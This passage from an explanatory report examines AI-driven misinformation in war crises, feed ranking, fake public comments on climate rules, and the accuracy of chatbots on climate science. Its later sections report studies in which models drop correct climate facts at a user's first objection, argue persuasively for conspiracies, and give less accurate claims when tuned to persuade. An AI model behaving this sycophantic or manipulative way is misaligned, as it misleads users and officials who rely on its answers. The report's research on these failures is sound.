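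Many of the fakes were also unlikely to provoke retaliation, because they showed victories for the side sharing them, and the country that had supposedly lost a port or a stadium knew that it hadn't. For example, one old video circulated as footage of an Indian attack on Kirana Hills, which BOOM's *All the misinformation around Operation Sindoor* (2025) describes as a Pakistani nuclear site. The video could excite the Indian public, but the Pakistani commanders who would have had to respond could check whether the site had been hit.

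Fake reports of attacks on the audience's own country are more dangerous, and some circulated too. Indian channels reported a suicide bombing by Pakistani terrorists at an army post in Rajouri that Indian authorities never confirmed. *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor*, from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, includes an old video presented as a missile strike on Delhi's airport. Unlike the government, millions of angry viewers could not check either claim quickly.

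False news of victory can also increase or reduce public pressure to keep fighting. People who believe their army has captured the enemy's capital may demand complete victory, or they may accept a ceasefire more readily because they think they have won. One AI-generated image showed India's prime minister making Pakistan's army chief sign the ceasefire agreement, which probably made the ceasefire more appealing to Indians. The reports on May 2025 measure views and shares, so they cannot establish which effect was stronger.

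### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides newer evidence. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is better evidence of how people handle fabricated media than of how a nuclear crisis would unfold.

AI played a larger part in the Iran-Israel-US war than in earlier wars. *Disinformation and War Propaganda in the Iran-Israel-US War* (Saka, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the war. According to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, 7% to 8% of Community Notes on X mentioned AI in the two months before the analysis, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election.

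The rise in these notes measures fakes only indirectly, because a note may wrongly label a genuine video as fake, and the search term "bot" would also match notes about automated accounts. Even so, at least nine in ten notes did not mention AI.

People often called genuine images and videos fake in this war. An American attack on a girls' school in Minab killed more than a hundred children. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* reports that Iranian opposition media and members of the diaspora dismissed genuine images of the victims as AI-generated or recycled, for reasons such as the lighting being too good. Many viewers also rejected genuine footage of Iranian missiles striking Tel Aviv, and the AI tools people used to check videos labelled real ones as fake (Manara Magazine, 2026). Grok, the chatbot on X, flagged videos of Israel's prime minister as deepfakes, which fuelled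 rumours about his whereabouts.

People can also make fakes to discredit the truth. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at a Gaza hospital. The altered picture circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An investigator traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

A president has dismissed real events in the same way. On 15 March 2026, Trump accused Iran of inventing "kamikaze boats". Cai (2026) notes in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* that Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden Iranian boats apparently attacking two tankers near Basra. At least one crew member died. Trump may have believed his accusation or found it convenient. In the same remarks, he rightly called the reported attack on the *Abraham Lincoln* false. Learning about that fake may have made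 him more confident in rejecting true reports.

Doubt about whether video is real would probably matter less for missile warning than for messages between governments, because states do not detect missiles by video. But a leader may go on television to offer an end to the fighting or to make a serious final threat. If the other side thinks the broadcast is a deepfake, it may miss a chance to end the crisis or do what the threat was meant to prevent.

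Survey experiments suggest that people still tend to believe video. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno presented more than 15,000 American adults with real political scandals. Politicians kept more support by calling the story fake when people had read about the scandal, but this was largely ineffective when people had seen it on video. The experiments concerned domestic politics, and people may be more likely to doubt a video from an enemy than one of their own politician.

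### Fakes that worked without AI

States can check reports against their own satellites, radars and diplomats, and they have long experience with forged documents and false reports. But these checks have already failed to catch much cruder fakes, so they may not stop better forgeries from influencing official decisions.

In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a hoax caller pretending to be India's foreign minister reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert for about a day. In December 2016, a website published a fabricated story in which a former Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

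Both cases show that a fake can reach senior officials in a nuclear-armed state and affect what they do. They also weaken the argument that AI in particular adds to the danger, since the 2008 caller used only a telephone and the website used only text. In both cases, someone exposed the fake before it led to fighting.

AI makes convincing fakes easier and cheaper to produce. A convincing impression of a foreign minister used to take a talented mimic, but software can now copy a voice from recordings. According to the Lowy Institute, someone has already used an imitation of US secretary of state Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from his counterparts. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises the analyst Herb Lin's argument that the volume of fakes is a concern as well as their quality. A flood of fabricated eyewitness accounts and images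 could overload intelligence analysts and leave them less time for each decision, even if they eventually identified every fake. Lin's three scenarios of nuclear escalation are hypothetical, but India's military had a mild version of the same problem when it spent 15% of its time on fake news.

### Calling back, and other remedies

The most direct way to check an alarming report about another country is to ask its government. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing. A working phone line between two militaries can therefore help end a fight in which both publics are hearing false reports, but the call is not evidence that the line corrected any particular report.

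The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, although Dumbacher says that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but none to Beijing. Such a link is useful only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants nuclear powers to strengthen their crisis channels with AI specifically in mind.

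A secure line also doesn't guarantee that the caller is honest. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned several Western counterparts to say that Ukraine was planning to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Drollette reports that the scholar Polina Sinovets believes Russia used deepfakes and other disinformation to support this false claim, to justify in advance a possible nuclear strike of its own while its troops retreated from Kherson. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim, and international inspectors found no sign of such a bomb. Direct contact let the Western governments respond to the claim, but they needed other evidence to judge whether it was true.

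Authentication could stop impostors more reliably. Officials who receive an unexpected call can hang up and ring back on a number they already have, which would probably have exposed the hoax in 2008. Governments can also digitally sign their statements and videos, so that software can check who issued them and whether anyone has altered them. They would have to protect the signing keys, since a hacker who can take over a port's official account might steal those too.

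Ordinary footage is much harder to authenticate. Technical standards exist for recording an image's origin and edits. But Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign images, most AI models do not mark their output and most platforms do not display such marks. She said provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war.

Publishing evidence early may reduce the demand for fakes. When India struck Pakistan in 2025, its officials quickly held press conferences and showed images of the damage. Jency Jacob, the managing editor of BOOM, said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that this satisfied Indian audiences at first, although misinformation surged on the same day. But governments often have military reasons to stay quiet. India did not confirm until June that it had lost fighter jets. During the Iran war, commercial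 satellite companies restricted their images of the Middle East, which delayed investigators trying to check claims.

Dumbacher proposes that intelligence agencies track where AI-derived information came from and tell policymakers when material is synthetic, as the US agency that analyses satellite images already does for machine-generated reports. Participants in emergency conference calls would consider only verified, unaltered data. Congress or the president could also require consultation with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or set aside time for intelligence staff to validate the information behind a launch decision.

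Extra time would help against crude fakes as well as good ones, and it would not require anyone to recognise AI-generated media. Dumbacher argues that the United States can wait because its forces could retaliate after an attack. India and Pakistan would find waiting harder because a missile can cross their shared border in minutes.

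## AI-driven misinformation and public belief about climate change

AI-driven misinformation about the climate can slow policy only through a series of steps: AI selects or creates misleading content, people see it, some of them change their minds, support for climate policy falls, and governments act later or do less. If one step is weak, it limits the whole effect, even if the others are strong.

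In *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation* (2023), written for a Nobel Prize summit six months after the release of ChatGPT, Galaz, Metzler and colleagues argued that three technologies could reinforce one another: generative AI makes false text and images easy to produce, automated accounts spread them, and recommender systems show them to the people most likely to react. Much of the writing on the subject is still theoretical. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published through 2024. Of those on social cohesion, which includes misinformation, 64% offered concepts or theory rather than data.

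### How a feed ranks a climate post

Most social media feeds rank posts by the reactions they are likely to get. For each post, a model estimates the chance that a particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

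The ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a careful post about sea levels and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. They have a 5% chance of liking a post that calls climate change a scam and a 2% chance of replying, perhaps to object. Counting only likes and replies, the careful post scores about 0.12 and the other about 0.30. The post calling climate change a scam therefore appears first, even though the user is half as likely to like it.

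Grist reports that in 2023 posts on X with the hashtag #climatescam got more likes and retweets than those with #climatecrisis or #climateemergency. A small, active group can produce many likes, so this doesn't mean most users are climate sceptics. But ranking systems learn from this kind of signal. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a 2025 paper, describes a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made an audience more polarised and led it to consume more extreme content.

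### Experiments that changed people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but there was no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Two others showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), neither change made opinions less polarised.

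These results seemed to show that the algorithms were not to blame, but *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that everyone outside the experiment still had the ordinary feed. Participants therefore saw posts that other people had chosen, shared and made popular under the old algorithm. An experiment on a few users cannot measure what would happen if the whole network changed.

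Later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users in summer 2023 to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Like the Meta researchers, they found that switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics, but they also found that switching it on did. The table shows results for people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment.

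| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The last row helps to explain why switching off the ranked feed had no effect. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after leaving it. The Meta experiment may have missed an influence that had already occurred. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

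The ranked feed also contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. In the United States, where climate views closely follow party lines, this probably means more sceptical posts and less reporting on climate science, though that is an inference. None of these experiments reported beliefs about climate change among its main results. The nearest measure is the shift in priorities towards issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, which could make climate a lower priority for people without changing what they believe about it. Partisanship did not change, and the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative posts.

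Ranking can also make people less hostile. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit, and found significant effects on three of its ten main outcomes: polarisation, good experiences on the platform and time spent there. According to the paper's title, the systems reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. The study found no significant effect on political knowledge, even though one system added news to increase it. Changing the ranking may therefore improve how people feel about their opponents more readily than what they know about a subject like climate change.

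### Fake floods

The clearest recent cases of AI-generated content about extreme weather come from China's floods and typhoons in the summer of 2026. In one Sichuan city, a man photographed a local park, used an AI program to make it look flooded, and posted the result with the park's location. Police went to the park and found the water calm, according to Qianlong's *视频丨AI生成视频拼接虚假场景 这些涉台风信息都是谣言！* (2026). Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen man used AI to alter official typhoon notices, disrupting relief work. *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response In China* (Pramanick, 2026) reports that false videos about power cuts set off panic buying.

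The cases that Qianlong and Global Times describe come from the police, who chose which ones to publicise, so they show that such fakes exist and can cause trouble, but not how common they are. Chinese authorities also have an interest in controlling what people say about a disaster. Not all of the cases involved AI. Police detained a man in Shanghai for reposting a July video of heavy rain as that day's flood, and another man for using AI to invent a woman's fatal fall.

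The police say the people they punished wanted attention. Nobody in these reports was trying to persuade the public that the climate is stable, and a fake flood makes the weather look more dangerous than it is. Such fakes might add to the liar's dividend by making real footage easier to dismiss, or they might make floods more frightening. None of the reports measures either effect. They are weak evidence that AI changes beliefs about climate change, although they are good evidence that it can hinder an emergency response.

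### When a model argues with a sceptic

Misinformation can shift climate beliefs even without AI. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti et al., 2023) showed real examples of it to some of the study's 6,816 participants. Their belief in climate change fell by 0.16 standard deviations, a small amount, and a measure of environmentally friendly behaviour fell by 0.24. Six kinds of warning or preparation beforehand gave almost no protection. A chatbot could have a larger effect because, unlike these fixed messages, it can answer the reader's objections.

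Early evidence on conversations with chatbots was encouraging. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had more than 3,000 people talk with GPT-3, a 2020 model, about climate change or Black Lives Matter. According to Grist, the participants who doubted established climate science, about a quarter of the total, tended to come away slightly closer to the scientific consensus, but they rated the chatbot about half a point lower on a five-point scale. Kaiping Chen, one of the researchers, saw this as a dilemma for companies, because users who dislike being corrected can move to a chatbot that agrees with them.

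Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found a larger effect. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and so could not be changed by evidence.

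Researchers soon tried the method on newer rumours and on beliefs about climate change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applied it to conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. In the first study, half of the 789 participants discussed the theories with Google's Gemini, a quarter read fixed information, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The last group let the researchers separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting with a machine. If the approach works while a story is still developing, it might also help against rumours after a flood or a wildfire.

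Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used dialogues with AI to address climate scepticism and inaction. Another 2025 study, *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, reported modest reductions in scepticism. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) concerns false ideas about climate action, and it cites research on the gap between what people say they will do and what they later do. That gap weakens most of these results, because a survey at the end of a chat doesn't measure how people later vote or what they buy.

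Correcting misinformation may not require a conversation. Bretter and colleagues (2025) studied misinformation about electric cars, such as the claim that they catch fire more often than petrol cars. A chat with ChatGPT reduced belief in it, but so did a fact sheet. If the facts account for most of this effect, AI's main contribution is to find the relevant ones quickly for each person.

### Why either side can use it

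A model that finds facts quickly can also find, select or invent support for a falsehood. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, which is the dilemma Chen described.

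*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A user can rarely check twenty claims in a few minutes, so a false claim may be as persuasive as a true one.

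A sceptic might tell an AI model that the climate has always changed. The model could explain how scientists distinguish natural changes from those caused by people, or it could just as easily list real warm periods from the past and leave out their causes. Both answers would be fluent, relevant and detailed. The answer the sceptic gets depends on the instructions and training that a company or campaign has given the model.

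True claims may still have an advantage over false ones when a model is required to be accurate. When the researchers in the conspiracy experiments instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, whereas a model arguing against a false theory can work well under that rule. A later conversation also reversed the false beliefs that the model had created. But these protections depend on someone choosing to use them. A campaign to mislead people can run an open model with its own instructions, and nobody would follow up with a correction.

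AI could also affect climate policy by changing how people vote, even without giving them false beliefs about the climate. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points. These are large effects for a single conversation, and bigger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. However, the participants were paid to take part, and voters outside an experiment can end the conversation whenever they like.

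### Is demand the limit?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, mainly because demand, not supply, limits misinformation. The internet already holds far more false stories than anyone can read, and a small group of people, who often seek them out, accounts for most of their readership. A million more false articles about the climate would not give this group more time to read, and other people would still ignore them.

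They make similar arguments about quality and personalisation. A false story does not need a realistic video, since an old photograph with a new caption can be enough. Campaigns could target their messages before chatbots appeared, and there is little evidence that targeting makes messages much more persuasive. A tailored message still has to reach its target, who may be paying attention to something else.

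Some of Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument has held up well. The old rain video in Shanghai misled people without AI, as did most of the false footage from the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personalisation adds little. And most persuasion experiments pay people to talk, which avoids the problem of reaching them. In real life, a determined sceptic has no reason to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that disagrees. *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* (2025) treats getting their attention as a separate problem.

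The experiment on X is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it suggests that demand is not fixed and that the ranking algorithm can help create it. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow activists they had not followed before. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would then show 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Those posts were not necessarily false. People wrote many of them, so this is evidence about AI that selects content rather than AI that generates it.

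Chatbots can also mislead people who aren't looking for misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier were mostly concerned with articles, images and posts that compete for attention. But more than a billion people now use AI, and many go to a chatbot with a question. Someone who would never search for climate denial might accept a misleading answer to a question about heat pumps. Because these users want information, the danger depends on how often the answers are wrong.

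The argument is therefore strongest as a reply to the fear that mass-produced articles will crowd out the truth. It is weaker as a reply to worries about feeds that shape what people want, or chatbots they already trust. It also depends on misinformation needing a willing audience, which it doesn't when the target is an official whose job is to consider letters from the public.

### Twenty thousand letters about gas heaters

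In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in the Los Angeles region, voted seven to five to reject rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to raise the share of electric models to 90% by 2036 and pay a fee on each gas appliance. The main aim was to reduce smog, although electric heaters can also reduce carbon emissions. The board usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal, but it had received more than 20,000 against these rules.

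CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, had generated the comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink had hired the company. He is a public affairs consultant and a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. The newspaper first reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. After publication, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters, although other campaigns were using the tool.

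The regulator has not established that AI wrote the letters either, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. There is better evidence that some people never sent the letters that carried their names. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two said they had written, and three knew nothing about it. One letter thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. But five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 letters were false, and Clevinger suggested that people might have forgotten sending them.

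The case shows how someone could imitate public opinion without changing it, though the evidence does not support the common account that AI defeated a climate policy. A campaign can sway a regulator by making it believe that thousands of residents are angry, even if nobody believes anything false about heaters. AI would make this easier to hide. Officials can spot 20,000 copies of a form letter, but a language model can write each letter differently, so a single campaign looks like thousands of independent opinions.

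County commissioners in North Carolina also replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had not written them. A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies disregard comments from AI systems, but such comments are difficult to identify. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the Los Angeles rules, warns that identity checks could discourage real people from commenting, while a flood of fake comments makes officials take every comment less seriously.

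### From belief to policy

Even if the letters influenced the board, they were only one of several pressures on it. LAist reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and that manufacturers and utilities had lobbied against them for months. Klink counted almost 40 local governments opposed to them. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an early version of the Los Angeles Times story, adds that about 250 people joined the meeting, and that many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and strain on the power grid. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that board members had the same worries when they agreed to consider weaker rules.

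If two members had changed sides, the result would have been reversed, so any of these pressures might have been decisive. The Los Angeles Times, citing agency insiders, concluded that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but the agency's spokeswoman would not comment on that. Some of the opposition was also reasonable, because a homeowner who can't afford to rewire a house has reason to dislike a fee on gas heaters even without misinformation.

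Belief and policy are weakly connected in other places too. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 89% wanted their governments to do more about climate change. Governments have moved much more slowly than that figure suggests. People can tell a pollster they want more action without paying anything, but they would pay a fuel tax every week. The companies that would lose from a policy also fight harder than the many people who would each gain a little.

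If a misinformation campaign reached one voter in ten and persuaded 3% of them to stop supporting a climate law, national support would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. That wouldn't change the outcome for a law with 65% support, but it would defeat one that would otherwise have passed a referendum with 50.2%. A feed that everyone uses for years could have a larger effect than a single campaign, especially if its content always favors the same side, but no experiment has run long enough to measure this.

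People's beliefs about what others think may be easier to distort than their own views. In Andre and colleagues' survey, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. People who think they are alone are less likely to contribute, and politicians who think voters are hostile to climate action are less likely to act. Fake letters and feeds full of angry activists could both widen the gap between actual and perceived support, even if they convince no one that the climate is not changing.

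## Chatbots as sources on climate science and climate policy

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London (UCL), examines how often chatbots give wrong answers about the climate. UNESCO and UCL presented it on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The researchers tested up to 33 language models in 13 languages on nine sets of questions, two of which they wrote for the study.

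The models did well on established facts and mostly worse on tasks that required judgement. The table combines figures from Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), Down To Earth and a Russian news report, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026).

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer textbook-style questions | 88–96% for the best models |
| State how confident scientists are in an IPCC finding | About 78% for leading models, 47% for the smallest open ones |
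| Judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | 71–77% for the strongest models, under 40% for the weakest |
| Say whether one policy would increase or reduce warming | Up to 94.5% |
| Say whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects | 33.8% on average |

The first row describes a real benefit. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists also judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. Few people can ask a climate scientist their questions. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Improving sustainability science communication* notes that scientists generally are not trained to explain their work to the public, while a language model can rephrase a difficult text to suit the reader.

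The weaker result on scientists' confidence matters because governments plan differently for likely outcomes than for remote ones. Models may also err in a consistent direction. Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, compared models' judgements with statements from the IPCC's 2023 report and found that the models often overestimated the effects of climate change, especially when asked to answer as a climate scientist. Chatbots can therefore mislead people about the climate without making them complacent.

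### When the user disagrees

The UNESCO and UCL researchers tested whether 15 models would keep to correct answers when challenged. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and finally presented invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, which could be as mild as "I don't think that's right".

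The 80% figure covers only the answers that eventually changed, though Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times in ten when users mildly disagreed. A fall of 31 to 35 points implies that about a third of the answers changed, so roughly a quarter of all answers changed after the first objection, and about two-thirds stayed the same throughout the argument.

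A good adviser reconsiders when someone presents new evidence, and a model that can't look up a source may reasonably hesitate over a study it has no record of. But most of the concessions came when the user said "I don't think that's right", which contains no evidence. The most likely explanation is therefore sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even against the evidence.

Models might have changed some of their answers without any pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that several earlier tests of this kind had no control in which researchers continued the conversation without objecting. Models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second try, as they did in the nuclear benchmark. But models that are right about 90% of the time on established climate facts can't be changing those answers at random very often, so a control would probably reduce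 the measured effect without removing it.

A model that never gave way to objections would also be flawed, because users are sometimes right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that objections overturned more than 40% of two very small models' correct answers but corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. The leading chatbots are far more capable, so these rates probably don't apply to them. Still, a chatbot's giving way in an argument may be little evidence that its first answer was wrong. Asking again in a new conversation, without revealing an opinion, is a better check.

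In the UNESCO and UCL test, a model's accuracy changed with what the user asserted, but not with whether the model was told that the user was a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic. A false claim attributed to a supposed climate scientist lowered accuracy by up to 12.9 points in a single exchange. An official who puts a mistaken assumption into a question may therefore get an answer that seems to confirm it.

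Average accuracy also doesn't show who gets the worst answers. Climate sceptics will often dispute a correct answer, while people who accept climate science have little reason to. The people with the most to learn are therefore the most likely to persuade a chatbot to abandon a correct answer. Conversations with AI did reduce false beliefs in some experiments, but in several of those the researchers had told the model to argue against the belief, an instruction ordinary users don't give.

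### How training on approval can cause this

Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Companies then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give those answers high scores.

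Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify a small tendency towards sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a simple version, in which a system drafts several answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose a model would endorse a user's false belief in 20% of its drafts, and the reward model always scored those drafts above the others. The user would get a false answer 20% of the time if the system wrote one draft, but 83% of the time if it wrote eight, because it would return a sycophantic answer whenever at least one draft was sycophantic. This example is extreme, since a real reward model also rewards accuracy.

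How strongly people reward agreement is less certain than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training chatbots on human approval therefore seems to encourage flattery only on some subjects and for some kinds of claim.

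Chatbots can be sycophantic about users' actions as well as about facts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An official who asks whether a favourite policy is sensible could get encouragement rather than an assessment, even if every fact in the answer is correct.

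Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, calls the tendency to agree with users a design flaw. If so, developers can reduce it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that models from Chinese developers kept to their claims 76% of the time when users disagreed, compared with 58% for models from American developers. The comparison was exploratory, and keeping to a claim is only good if the claim is true. But a gap that large suggests that models need not concede as readily as many now do.

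### Why two policies don't simply add up

The policy questions tested whether models could work out what a measure would do. The researchers checked 656 questions against En-ROADS, a simulator of the world's energy system and climate built by the non-profit organisation Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative. Users set policies such as a carbon price, and it calculates future emissions and warming.

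A carbon tax and a subsidy for wind power show why pairs of policies are difficult. Suppose a small grid gets 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity from coal, which emits about 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, compared with about 0.4 tonnes for gas. The subsidy adds 20 MWh of wind power, which replaces the dirtiest power on the grid. The tax makes coal so expensive that gas plants replace it.

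| Policy | Coal (MWh) | Gas (MWh) | Wind (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Saving (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Subsidy alone | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Tax alone | 0 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 38 |

The separate savings add up to 50 tonnes, but together the policies save only 38. Once the tax has removed the coal, the wind farms replace gas, which is cleaner, so they save less. A government that added the two figures would overestimate its savings by about a third.

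Other pairs of policies reinforce each other. An electric car saves little carbon if coal plants supply its power and much more if wind farms do, so a subsidy for electric cars achieves more alongside a policy that cleans up the grid. Some pairs barely interact. To tell these cases apart, a model has to work out what each policy replaces and how the other policy changes that.

The models averaged 33.8% on such questions, while choosing at random among the three answers would score 33.3%. Comparing this with the 94.5% for single policies is somewhat unfair, because 94.5% was the best result and 33.8% was an average. The Russian report gives a range of 72% to 89% for single policies. Those questions were also easier to guess, since a policy either increases or reduces warming. Even so, accuracy was clearly much lower on the three-answer questions.

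The models could have scored near chance without guessing. A model that always assumed two policies would overlap, for example, would score whatever share of the questions had "less" as the answer. The format could also have lowered scores because almost any two policies interact a little. Whoever writes the questions must decide how small a difference counts as "the same", and a model that reasoned correctly might draw that line elsewhere. But changing the format would not fix everything, because the models did even worse when they had to estimate changes in temperature.

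En-ROADS is also a model with its own assumptions, and another simulator might give different results on close cases. The test shows that a chatbot's unaided judgement is no substitute for a simulation. Most people's judgement is no substitute either, and policy advisers might also do badly without a simulator.

### Giving the model a simulator

The obvious remedy is to let the model use the En-ROADS simulator. It would need four runs: one with neither policy, one with each policy alone and one with both. Comparing the savings would then take only simple arithmetic, so a model that could operate the simulator reliably should do far better than 33.8%.

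Researchers have begun to build systems of this kind. *Reflexive Evidence-Based Multimodal Learning for Clean Energy Transitions* (2025) describes ClimateAgents, which combines language models with data analysis and simulation to study questions such as how access to clean cooking fuel affects emissions. Its developers wrote in November 2025 that automatically generating code for complex simulations was not yet feasible. Models have since become much better at writing and running code, so that obstacle is probably smaller now.

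A chatbot using a simulator could still make mistakes when translating a real law, with its exemptions and delays, into the simulator's settings. It could also run the right simulation and then abandon the result when the user objected. An official could guard against both errors by asking for the settings and output along with the conclusion, so that a colleague could repeat the calculation.

### The same question in another language

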